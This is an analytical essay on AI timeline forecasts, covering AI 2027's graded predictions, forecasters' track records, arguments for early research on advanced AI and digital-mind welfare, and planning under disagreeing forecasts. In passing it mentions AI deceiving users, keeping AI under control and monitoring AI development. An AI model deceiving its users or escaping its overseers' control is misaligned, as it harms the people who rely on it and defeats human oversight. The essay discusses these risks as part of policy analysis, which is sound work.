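The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Progress fell short most clearly on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace the AI Futures Project had intended to predict, but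 only 0.66 times the pace on the graph it originally published, which contained an error.

The overall figure of 65% depends on how the group combined these results. Averaging categories gives 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, because 7 of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, had estimated that events were about one month behind schedule after six months, a pace of about 83%.

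A pace converts directly into a date:

actual wait = wait in the scenario ÷ pace

The scenario's dramatic year runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 more likely because it expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

By August the grade had risen to between 70% and 90%, but the two grades aren't directly comparable because Lifland and colleagues had dropped the older predictions from the calculation, including the very inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores. They had good reason to look at recent progress, but the change probably accounts for some of the improvement. Their largest error was predicting that AI would become a much bigger issue for the public. The survey they used to measure this showed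 no change. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects under state control by mid-2026, but apparently it hadn't.

After METR's study of Anthropic appeared, Lifland and colleagues calculated that its results, taken at face value, put AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. The group's forecast dates had moved from later than 2027 back to 2027 in less than a year.

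### Sound updating or instability?

Changing a forecast is not a fault if nobody could have predicted the direction of the change. In 2025 the group moved its forecast later, and in 2026 it moved it earlier three times, but this record is too short to reveal a bias. Over a longer period, forecasts have more clearly drifted earlier. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2070. The AI Impacts surveys and the Metaculus question on weakly general AI have also moved much earlier. Repeated revisions in one direction, by people using different methods, suggest that forecasters were slow to react to what they saw.

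Comparing only median dates can also make a moderate change in a forecaster's view look like a dramatic reversal. If the forecaster's cumulative probability rises by five percentage points a year around the median, adding ten points to the probability for every year moves the median two years earlier.

Forecasters should not always become more certain as time passes. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that uncertainty should shrink on average but could grow if AI progressed slowly, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

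The November revision is harder to defend as routine updating. In August even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November, which is what the group takes METR's report to imply. A good forecaster sees a few 4% events, but an event like this should also reduce trust in the model. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a better model would have given the speed-up a 30% chance. After the speed-up, the chance that the model is badly wrong becomes

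(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.04) ≈ 45%

Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a SAR. That date comes from the model that had just failed, but their simpler extrapolations, which rely on it less, range from July 2027 to mid-2028. The direction of the revision therefore looks sound if METR is right about the speed-up. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.3, which METR also considers possible, the group has overreacted.

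The group's confidence in August also deserves some suspicion. Three methods of predicting when the Automated Coder would arrive gave almost the same answer, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more certain. But Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs for all three. The group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and it changed its forecast substantially three months later.

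### Counting the hits

People remember Simon's prediction because it failed so badly. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, and Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI. Case studies can explain why a forecast went wrong, but they can't show how often forecasts go wrong, and successful forecasts attract less attention. In 2021, for example, Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", an account of the next five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period up to 2025, though he isn't a neutral judge because he co-wrote *AI 2027*.

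Complete records are more useful. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 of the forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were, which is hard to judge because they came without probabilities. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, avoided this problem by attaching a confidence level to each of his yearly predictions, such as 70% for more efficient learning of Atari games. He could then calculate a Brier score instead of relying on a count of right and wrong answers.

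Even bold forecasts often have mixed results. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades the major predictions of a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It judges that three are on track and that one, which said open-source models would fade, is clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade.

### Which way the errors go

Since about 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how soon AI would pass tests of knowledge, mathematics and software. Test designers have made the same mistake. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. But forecasters can also overcorrect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses an AI Digest survey in which forecasters expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%.

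Forecasts about deployment have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* was right that AI agents for personal errands would struggle to find users in 2025, but wrong about public attention. Revenue grew faster than people expected, and participants in the AI Digest survey forecast only about half of the leading companies' actual combined revenue. So even when abilities arrive early, their use doesn't always arrive late. Companies bought coding agents quickly, while habits, politics and public opinion changed more slowly.

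Physical tasks have usually come later than forecast. In 2016 the median researcher gave robots an even chance of folding laundry as well as people by early 2022, and a 90% chance by 2026. In November 2026 Erdil still listed laundry folding among the things to expect in the coming year. The same list included AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam. The 2016 researchers gave AI an even chance of mastering any randomly chosen computer game by 2026, so if Erdil is right, that forecast was about a year too early.

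## Why do some researchers and philosophers say the study should begin before the systems exist?

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, and no forecaster's record is good enough to show which of them to believe. It might seem sensible to wait until the date is clearer before studying what such AI would mean. Some researchers and philosophers argue that waiting would be a mistake. Their case rests on four premises:

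1. There is a real chance that AI far more capable than today's will arrive within decades.
2. A great deal would depend on how people handle it.
3. Some of the work needed to handle it well takes years, and is harder or useless afterwards.
4. Work done now can help.

If all four premises are true, some of the work should start now, but the argument doesn't establish how much or which work. Timelines support the first premise and help show how urgent the third is, but they aren't evidence about whether the work would help.

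### Practical and philosophical reasons

The idea that the stakes are very large is older than most AI research. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He expected the machine to design better machines, which would make it the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers have worried more about that condition than about building the machine soon.

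Chalmers gives two reasons for studying the subject. The practical one is that machines of this kind could end poverty and cure every known disease, or could end the human race. He argues that if there is "even a small chance" of that, people should consider how to improve the outcome.

The other reason is philosophical. Philosophers have to say what intelligence is before they can judge whether a machine could become far more intelligent than people. To judge whether that would be good, they also need a view on how intelligence relates to value. Unlike the practical reason, this one doesn't depend on the four premises or on any date. Someone who gives AGI no chance this century could still find the questions worth studying, as philosophers have long studied imaginary cases.

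### How small can the chance be?

Suppose a research programme costs C. Let V be what people stand to lose if they handle much more capable AI badly, and let q be how much the programme reduces the chance of that loss. If p is the probability that such AI arrives when the work can still matter, the programme is worth its cost when

p × q × V > C

or, solving for the probability,

p > C ÷ (q × V)

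For example, a programme might cost $100 million a year for twenty years, or $2 billion in total, and the possible loss might be $10 trillion, less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year.

| Reduction in the chance of the loss | Smallest probability of AI that justifies the cost |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2% |
| 0.1 points | 20% |
| 0.02 points | 100% |

The amounts are invented, but they show that the argument depends more on how much the work helps than on whether AGI comes in 2035 or 2055. If the work helps by a whole percentage point, almost any published forecast makes AGI likely enough to justify the money. LEAP's experts, for example, gave AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. If the work helps by less than a fiftieth of a point, it isn't worth the money even if AGI is certain.

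80,000 Hours defends acting on a disputed forecast with a comparison. If 30% of experts say an aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't, a passenger shouldn't board just because there is no consensus. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats disagreement among experts as a reason to do nothing. But the passenger has an obvious and easy remedy, staying off the plane, whereas with AI people also disagree about the remedy.

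Chalmers's phrase "even a small chance" is open to the objection that the same reasoning could justify almost any project, because anyone can imagine a big enough disaster for it to prevent. If large enough stakes can make up for any small probability, then a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁵ future lives counts for as much as saving 1,000 people for certain. A fanciful scheme with those odds should then be funded before a hospital that is sure to save 900.

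The argument doesn't need such numbers, though. The loss in the example is large but not astronomical, and the forecasts give probabilities of tens of per cent. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a thousand could still accept the argument. One researcher's chance of making the difference may be tiny, but so is that of one engineer working on flood defences, and one person's work takes correspondingly few resources.

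The objection does succeed against a weaker defence. Someone who can't show that a project has any clear prospect of helping can replace the $10 trillion with the value of every future generation. Even a q of one in a trillion may then be enough to justify the project, so the formula no longer rules out any project.

### Working backwards from the date

The third premise concerns how long the work takes. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that when to start on a problem depends both on when it will arrive and on how long a solution will take. He imagines that astronomers find a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on deflecting it, because nobody could say in advance how long that would take.

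Russell had already made the point in 2014 with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they asked how people would respond if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. They thought people surely wouldn't just tell the aliens to call when they got here and promise to leave the lights on, but that the world was treating AI in more or less this way. TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts a later version from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which the aliens give 30 to 50 years' notice by email and receive an automatic out-of-office reply.

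These stories support the point about lead time but not the forecast. The asteroid and the aliens are certain to come, and people can't choose what they are like, whereas AGI may not come for a century, and people are building it themselves, so they can change the design or stop. The complaint about neglect was fairer in 2014, when the four scientists saw little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes. By 2026 Anthropic was publishing reports on the risks of its models, and METR was reviewing them.

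The survey forecasts show what lead time means in practice. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. A twenty-year programme that begins in 2026 ends in 2046, so on that curve it has about an even chance of finishing too late. The curve also put roughly 9% of the probability before 2026, and HLMI hasn't arrived. Leaving out those years gives

(0.49 − 0.09) ÷ (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.44

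or 44%. The researchers who answered in 2024 gave a median of 2042, which would push the figure up again.

Other forecasts give quite different chances of finishing too late. The figures below come from drawing straight lines between the published points, without correcting for the years that have already passed.

| Forecast | AI arrives before a ten-year programme ends (2036) | AI arrives before a twenty-year programme ends (2046) |
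|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, HLMI | About 30% | About 50% |
| 2023 survey, FAOL | About 10% | About 15% |
| LEAP experts, AGI (spring 2026) | About 15% | About 33% |
| Metaculus, general AI (October 2025) | About 55% | About 75% |

Even the lowest figure in the last column is too high for someone planning a twenty-year programme to ignore. But the benefit of starting early depends on how much it reduces the chance of finishing too late. On LEAP's forecast, that chance is about 33% for a programme that runs from 2026 to 2046 and about 48% for one that runs from 2036 to 2056. If the programme is useless until it is complete, the ten-year head start makes a difference in only about 15% of cases, when AGI arrives between 2046 and 2056. So p is about 15% for the choice between starting now and starting in ten years. That is well above the 2% in the first row of the earlier table, but below the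 20% in the second.

### Philosophy with a deadline

Much valuable research doesn't have to come first. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a way to tell which does. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, quotes the passage and discusses it from a mathematician's point of view. Bostrom thinks of a discovery as something that makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been, so roughly

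value of a discovery = value of having the answer for a year × years gained

By this measure, the value of finding a brilliant proof that someone else would have found a year later is the value of having it a year sooner. Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important but didn't.

Bostrom concludes that people could leave some of the "eternal questions" in philosophy and mathematics for more capable minds, and meanwhile work on making sure that such minds come into existence and that the transition goes well. He calls this philosophy with a deadline, and told the interviewer Johnathan Bi that the idea dates from his late teens. In a footnote in the book, he suggests only that some of the best minds might switch to problems where an early answer matters, not that everyone should give up pure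 mathematics.

The part about mathematics looks much better in late 2026 than it did in 2014, because AI has recently solved a run of problems. Solving one of them in 2014 would have given the world the answer twelve years earlier, not the century or more it might have seemed. Philosophy hasn't reached that stage. When METR had models score philosophical arguments in 2026, the models did worse than people, so a philosopher who put off a question in 2014 was still waiting for the more capable successor.

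Haggstrom tests Bostrom's measure on a case in which two teams announced different proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose that without them the proof would have taken another ten years. By that measure, neither team gained any time, because the other would have published anyway, yet together they gained ten years. The measure makes sense for a whole field but can give strange results for individual researchers.

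A commenter on Haggstrom's post raises a more practical difficulty, which is that nobody knows when an answer will matter. Google's search engine at first relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which is about a century old. Google would have lost nothing if mathematicians had found the theorem fifty years later, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. Haggstrom replies that researchers already have to choose their problems under this uncertainty and can only do their best. AI is easier in one respect, because people can name some of the decisions they will face, such as whether to let an AI system run a company's research.

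### Could superintelligent AI do the rest?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that people should not work only on making AI do what they want and leave every other problem to later AI, even if that AI will be very good at answering questions. They think AI that can do research could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade, and that this acceleration is more likely than not to come this century.

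They agree that some work should wait. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster, and there is little to gain from preparing for advanced nanotechnology now. But some problems may come before the AI that could solve them. A political leader might use moderately capable AI to take permanent control of a country. More capable AI couldn't easily undo this later, because the new ruler would control it.

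Other opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. Suppose the United States and China each think they might. A country might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. If the value of a share x is √x, for example, the guarantee is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45 and the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Both countries could therefore gain from a promise to share, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that promise. The winner might also have no reason to keep an earlier promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it would be very hard to make such a commitment credible.

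AI researchers have a similar opportunity. They can influence a company by refusing to work for it, but they will lose most of that power once AI can do their jobs. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so this opportunity may not last much longer.

Another reason to start early is that AI may not speed up human institutions much. Negotiators can take years to agree on a treaty, and a politician's term lasts for years however fast technology moves. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

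AI advisers might help people decide faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. But officials have to be allowed to use them, and have to trust them enough to listen. In early 2025, civil servants on sensitive work in the United States and Britain couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Changing the rules on which models officials can use takes time, and that work can begin before anyone knows what superintelligence will look like.

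MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that little is lost if much of this preparation proves unnecessary. For example, a company can promise to adopt a safety measure if tests find a particular dangerous ability. If the ability never appears, the company has paid mainly for the tests. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke has started coming under the kitchen door. The comparison works for research posts and conditional promises, but less well for some of their other proposals, such as slowing AI development at its fastest point, because a delay also postpones any cures and other benefits.

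### Studying something nobody has built

The fourth premise, that work now can help, has drawn some of the sharpest criticism. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away and couldn't see how to work on it productively so early. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, quotes him at length.

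Russell answers that companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI, whereas nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He says a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they got there. His reply addresses Ng's point that the problem is far off, and few forecasters in 2026 would expect a wait of centuries. The reply doesn't show that anyone could have done useful work at the time.

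The economist Robin Hanson makes that second point in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. Russell wants researchers to rebuild the foundations of AI so that machines no longer pursue fixed objectives. Hanson thinks the case for this large request is far too weak, because people don't know even the rough outlines of such distant systems. An engineer in 1880 could have worried about air traffic but would have struggled to design a useful control tower.

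This objection is stronger the further off AGI is. If AGI arrives by 2032, it will probably resemble the systems of 2026, which researchers can already test. If it arrives in 2060, it may work quite differently, and technical research on today's models may be of little use. A longer lead time therefore allows an earlier start, but also makes it more likely that early technical work won't apply to the systems that are eventually built.

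Work on institutions depends less on how AI systems are designed. A rule about who may authorise a dangerous experiment, or an agreement between countries to share the gains from AI, could apply to many kinds of system. But unexpected developments could still undermine general principles. For example, a rule that holds "the system" responsible may not make sense if AI turns out to be a large population of cheap copies rather than a single powerful machine.

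One could also wait until the problem is easier to work on. A commenter on the reading-group post points out that people would notice Mars filling up, but might not notice when technical work on AI safety had become possible, and by the time they did, it might be too late. The commenter suggests that sceptics name in advance the test result or expert forecast that would change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly propose agreeing on a trigger for recognising the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the automation of half of machine-learning researchers' work. A trigger would be a reasonable compromise for design-specific work if it left enough time to do that work.

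### AI that might have interests of its own

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, as a dog's do. Whether AI could have moral status is perhaps the clearest case of an old philosophical problem with a deadline, because people may have to decide how to treat such systems, or whether to create them, before anyone knows the answer.

Chalmers argued in 2023 that successors to today's language models might be conscious before long. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo, Chalmers and colleagues see a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic". A conscious system has subjective experiences, such as pleasure or pain. An agentic system pursues goals of its own, which the report treats as another possible basis for moral status, so the argument can also interest people who doubt that machines will ever feel anything.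 Long and colleagues conclude that AI companies have a responsibility to start taking the matter seriously now.

Philosophers are divided on conscious AI, but few treat the idea as absurd. Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* cites a survey in which 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems will be conscious, while 35% accepted or leaned towards the view that flies are. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks conscious AI is far off and perhaps impossible, still considers it unwise to rule it out.

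The most detailed forecasts come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which asked 67 people in February and March 2025 for probabilities and their reasons. It defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to count only those with at least roughly the same capacity for welfare as a typical human. The median participant thought digital minds were 90% likely to be possible in principle and 73% likely ever to exist. The median chance that one would exist by 2025 was only 4.5%, but it rose to 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040. It reached 50% for 2050 and 65% for the end of the century.

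Answers varied a great deal with people's backgrounds:

| Group | Number of people | Median chance of digital minds by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 35% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% |

People who study digital minds gave among the highest figures, and professional forecasters gave the lowest. Seven forecasters are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern fits Caviola and Saad's warning that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important. A separate survey by Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues had a larger and more representative sample of AI researchers, and its median date for a 50% chance was also 2050, which is some evidence against a large bias. However,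 members of the American public gave the same date, which may mean that the researchers knew little more about the question than anyone else.

These forecasts also depend on AGI timelines. In Caviola and Saad's survey, 89% of participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, and many gave the pace of AI progress as a reason for their dates. If their AGI forecasts are too early, their forecasts for digital minds are probably too early as well.

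The number of digital minds could grow quickly after the first one. Survey participants considered a case in which the first digital mind is a machine-learning system that arrives by 2040. Their median answer was that within five years of its arrival, digital minds together could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. Five years is a short time to write laws for a new kind of being, and when the survey came out, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for it.

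Sebo and Long had earlier argued that even a 0.1% chance of conscious AI by 2030 would be a reason to prepare. They think the real chance is much higher, but chose a low figure to be generous to sceptics. Their argument is more open to the small-probability objection than the general one is. If a 0.1% chance of mistreating a billion beings counts as much as certainly mistreating a million, a very unlikely event could dominate policy. People who accept the survey's median for 2030, which is 200 times as high, don't need the lower figure, but sceptics still have to decide whether 0.1% is too small to act on.

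People could be wrong about AI consciousness in either direction, so the case for study doesn't assume that AI will be conscious. They may cause suffering on a huge scale if they treat conscious systems as tools, or sacrifice human interests for nothing if they treat tools as conscious. The philosopher Carissa Véliz warns that companies could also escape blame for harm that their algorithms cause. Asking the systems wouldn't settle whether they are conscious, since a model that learned from human writing could describe feelings whether or not it had any.

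A more serious doubt is whether twenty years of research would help. Philosophers have argued about consciousness for centuries without agreeing on a theory, and a programme to find one may well fail. Its supporters can reply that policy doesn't need a complete theory. MacAskill and Moorhouse think rules for digital minds shouldn't depend on agreement about which systems are conscious. They suggest, for example, a right to leave a situation permanently, which would prevent an operator from restoring a saved copy that had objected to the situation. Anthropic has begun assessing its models' welfare and has started a research programme on the subject. But a protection that suits a human may do nothing for a system whose experiences, if it has any, are completely unlike ours.

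### What the money and attention could do instead

Some critics accept that advanced AI might matter one day but want people to deal with the harm AI is doing now. Ng considered lost jobs a bigger worry than evil machines. Caviola and Saad cite Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, and separately Tim Crane, as arguing that more tangible problems should come before digital minds.

This objection affects the cost side of the formula, because the real cost of a programme is the good that the same money and people would otherwise have done. Suppose that $2 billion spent on present harms would do $20 billion worth of good. The new programme then has to do more than $20 billion worth of good. If it reduces the chance of a $10 trillion loss by one percentage point, the smallest probability that justifies it rises from 2% to 20%. LEAP's forecast of about 33% by 2046 is still above that threshold, but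 the 2023 survey's forecast of about 15% for the full automation of labour is below it.

The best reply is that the two kinds of work don't always compete. A reliable way to find out whether a model is deceiving its users would help people now and when models are more capable. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour better advice for officials because it would help with many problems at once, and it would be useful now too. The sums involved may also be small compared with what companies spend on building AI. When Haggstrom reviewed Bostrom's book in 2014, only a tiny fraction of the many thousands of AI researchers showed a serious interest in how to control advanced AI.

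Attention is harder to expand than a research budget. A parliament has time for only so many bills, and an expert who spends a year on the rights of digital minds isn't spending it on biased hiring software. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey saw the same problem within the field, where AI welfare and AI safety work may compete for funding, talent and regulators' attention. Work on present harms also has an advantage that the formula leaves out, which is that people can check within a few years whether a remedy worked, whereas the benefit of preparing for AGI is an estimate until AGI arrives.

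### Who gains from the argument?

Many people who call for early study also have something to gain from it. Researchers who work on advanced AI need grants, and a company's warnings about the power of its future products also promote those products. 80,000 Hours notes that the heads of AI companies are selected for optimism and want to raise money, though they also see the next generation of systems before anyone else. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* has one co-author who worked at Anthropic and two others who worked at Eleos AI, an organisation that studies AI welfare.

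Some people also have an interest in dismissing these concerns, so motives don't settle who is right. A company that sells AI has good reason to deny that its product is dangerous, and even more reason to deny that it has rights. Russell suspects that some AI researchers dismissed the risks because they saw any mention of them as an attack on their field.

The forecasts mostly don't depend on the word of people who stand to gain from AI research. LEAP's superforecasters, who have no special stake in it, gave AGI the same chance this century as the experts did. The history of treaties and elections can provide evidence for the claim about lead times.

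The claim that work now can help is hard to test, because the people best able to judge research on advanced AI are usually the people doing it or paying for it, and no one can yet compare a world that prepared with one that didn't. Funders could reduce the problem by asking critics such as Hanson to review projects, and by having researchers state beforehand what result would show that a project had failed. Neither step would show how much the work will matter when the systems arrive, which is what the argument depends on most.

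## How should research and planning use forecasts that disagree?

In late 2026, well-informed people expect comparable milestones anywhere from 2027 to the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project estimates a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, even though its definition of AGI requires less ability. Governments, funders and researchers still have to decide now what to work on.

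### Why the forecasts differ

Differences in definitions, evidence, models and judgement all contribute to the gap between these two forecasts, though definitions account for little of it. LEAP's conditions on price and availability make its date later, but running costs are falling so fast that price alone shouldn't add a decade.

The two groups also had different evidence, because LEAP's members answered in the spring, before METR's study of Anthropic. But even before that study, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher by about 2030. The study also changed many forecasts, so a planner who treats each one as separate support for 2027 is counting the same study several times.

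The models behind forecasts matter more than their dates. In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe three views of what happens once AI reaches human level at key tasks. The first is that AI improves quickly but continuously, with visible effects along the way. The second is that automated research compresses years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory. The third is that shortages of hardware, data or ideas could put a decade or more between AI that can do all AI research and superintelligence. People who agree about today's systems can therefore still give very different dates.

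The rest is a matter of judgement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In METR's study, for example, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data may not settle the argument.

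### Scenarios instead of dates

Sarma and colleagues propose using forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation. An agency planning for AI would prepare both for automated AI research in the next few years and for slower progress, and would decide in advance what evidence should make it reconsider.

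The evidence to watch depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, even if only its developer has access. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, but governments need years to pass the legislation and set up the administration behind it, so they have to do both beforehand.

Some investments are useful on almost any timeline, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate. The value of other measures depends on timing. Strict emergency rules make the most sense if dangerous AI is close. If it isn't, they may burden small companies more than large ones and discourage useful research.

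This approach makes an exact date less necessary, but it still requires probabilities. An agency that can afford only one of two programmes has to judge which scenario is likelier. People who agree on the probabilities may still choose differently because they weigh the same risk differently, as an investor and a security official do.

### Have the triggers been met?

Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise their longer timelines if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

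By December 2026, AI was close to the first milestone on tests but not in ordinary work. In September, GPT-6 Astra had a 50% time horizon of about one working week. At METR's latest doubling rate, the horizon would reach two weeks in late December. But in October, agents working alone on real requests at OpenAI completed only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The trigger also doesn't specify a success rate. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an app like Slack, the workplace messaging service, which might take a programmer weeks. If one demonstration is enough, AI may have met the condition before RAND published it.

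Whether AI has automated half of AI research depends on what "substantially" means. By August, Claude was doing large chunks of the work in over 90% of Anthropic's research but leading only 26% of it. If the share it leads keeps growing as fast as it did from January to August, it will reach 50% around March 2027. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, but Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks the study sharpens the question of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

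Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time its pace of progress doubles. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had reached that threshold after she read her colleagues' report, and Anthropic now says the same. But some of METR's public estimates put the speed-up above twofold and others below, so whether Anthropic has met the threshold can depend on the method used.

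Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against responding automatically when a trigger is met. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests designed to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. People disagree at the time about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. But if a trigger commits nobody to anything, people can explain it away when it is met. A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance what to measure, who will judge the result and when a review will take place, but leave the response open.

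A trigger also has to come early enough. Two working weeks are 80 hours and a working year is about 2,000, so

log₂(2,000 ÷ 80) ≈ 4.6 doublings

separate a two-week horizon from a one-year horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, that gives planners about 17 months' notice, and at the older rate of seven months about 32. Either may be enough to improve a laboratory's security, but 17 months is very little time to pass a law and build a new system of support for workers.

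### A short project or a long one?

Suppose a researcher can choose between two projects. Project A takes two years and is worth 1. It might be a test for a weakness in current models. Project B takes ten years and is worth 3, and might be a new field of research. Each counts only if the researcher finishes before much more capable AI arrives. If S(t) is the chance that it hasn't arrived after t years, then

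value of A = 1 × S(2)

value of B = 3 × S(10)

| Forecast | S(2) | S(10) | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Slow | 98% | 75% | 0.98 | 2.25 |
| Equal weight on both | 89% | 47.5% | 0.89 | 1.43 |

A is better if progress is fast, and B is better if it is slow. Someone who can't decide between the forecasts should choose B, because it gains far more than A if progress is slow than it loses if progress is fast. A is the better choice only for someone more than 86% sure of the fast forecast.

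B is the better choice whenever S(10) is more than a third of S(2). Even a forecaster who gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within two years should choose B if they also give it a 40% chance of not arriving within ten, because B is then worth 1.2 and A is worth 0.5. If AI arrives in the next two years, neither project helps, so that possibility shouldn't affect the choice between them.

The example assumes that A is a single opportunity. Someone who could finish five such projects in ten years would do better with those on either forecast. It also assumes that B is worthless until it is complete. If 0.4 of its value came after two years, B would be worth

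0.4 × 0.80 + 2.6 × 0.20 = 0.84

on the fast forecast, and would narrowly beat A. A long project that produces something useful early is therefore much safer.

### Broad or short timelines?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and he puts 80% of the probability between three and 100 years from now. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that it will arrive within five years. A book takes about five years to be written and have an effect, so on Ord's forecast it keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline.

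A later arrival also changes which work is useful. By 2035, the leading companies and the kind of AI may be different, and the public may be much angrier. A plan that relies on today's officials and chip supply could fail, and a proposal with no political chance now might succeed.

The opposing view is that most people should focus on short timelines even if later dates are quite likely. Its supporters argue that society will be least prepared if AI comes soon, that few people are working on that case, and that remedies are easier to design for systems that resemble today's. Work aimed at an early date may still help if AI comes later, whereas a ten-year project can't help if AI arrives in three years. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord accepted much of this and said that governments still give too little weight to AI arriving soon. But he disagreed with advising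 people in general to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two.

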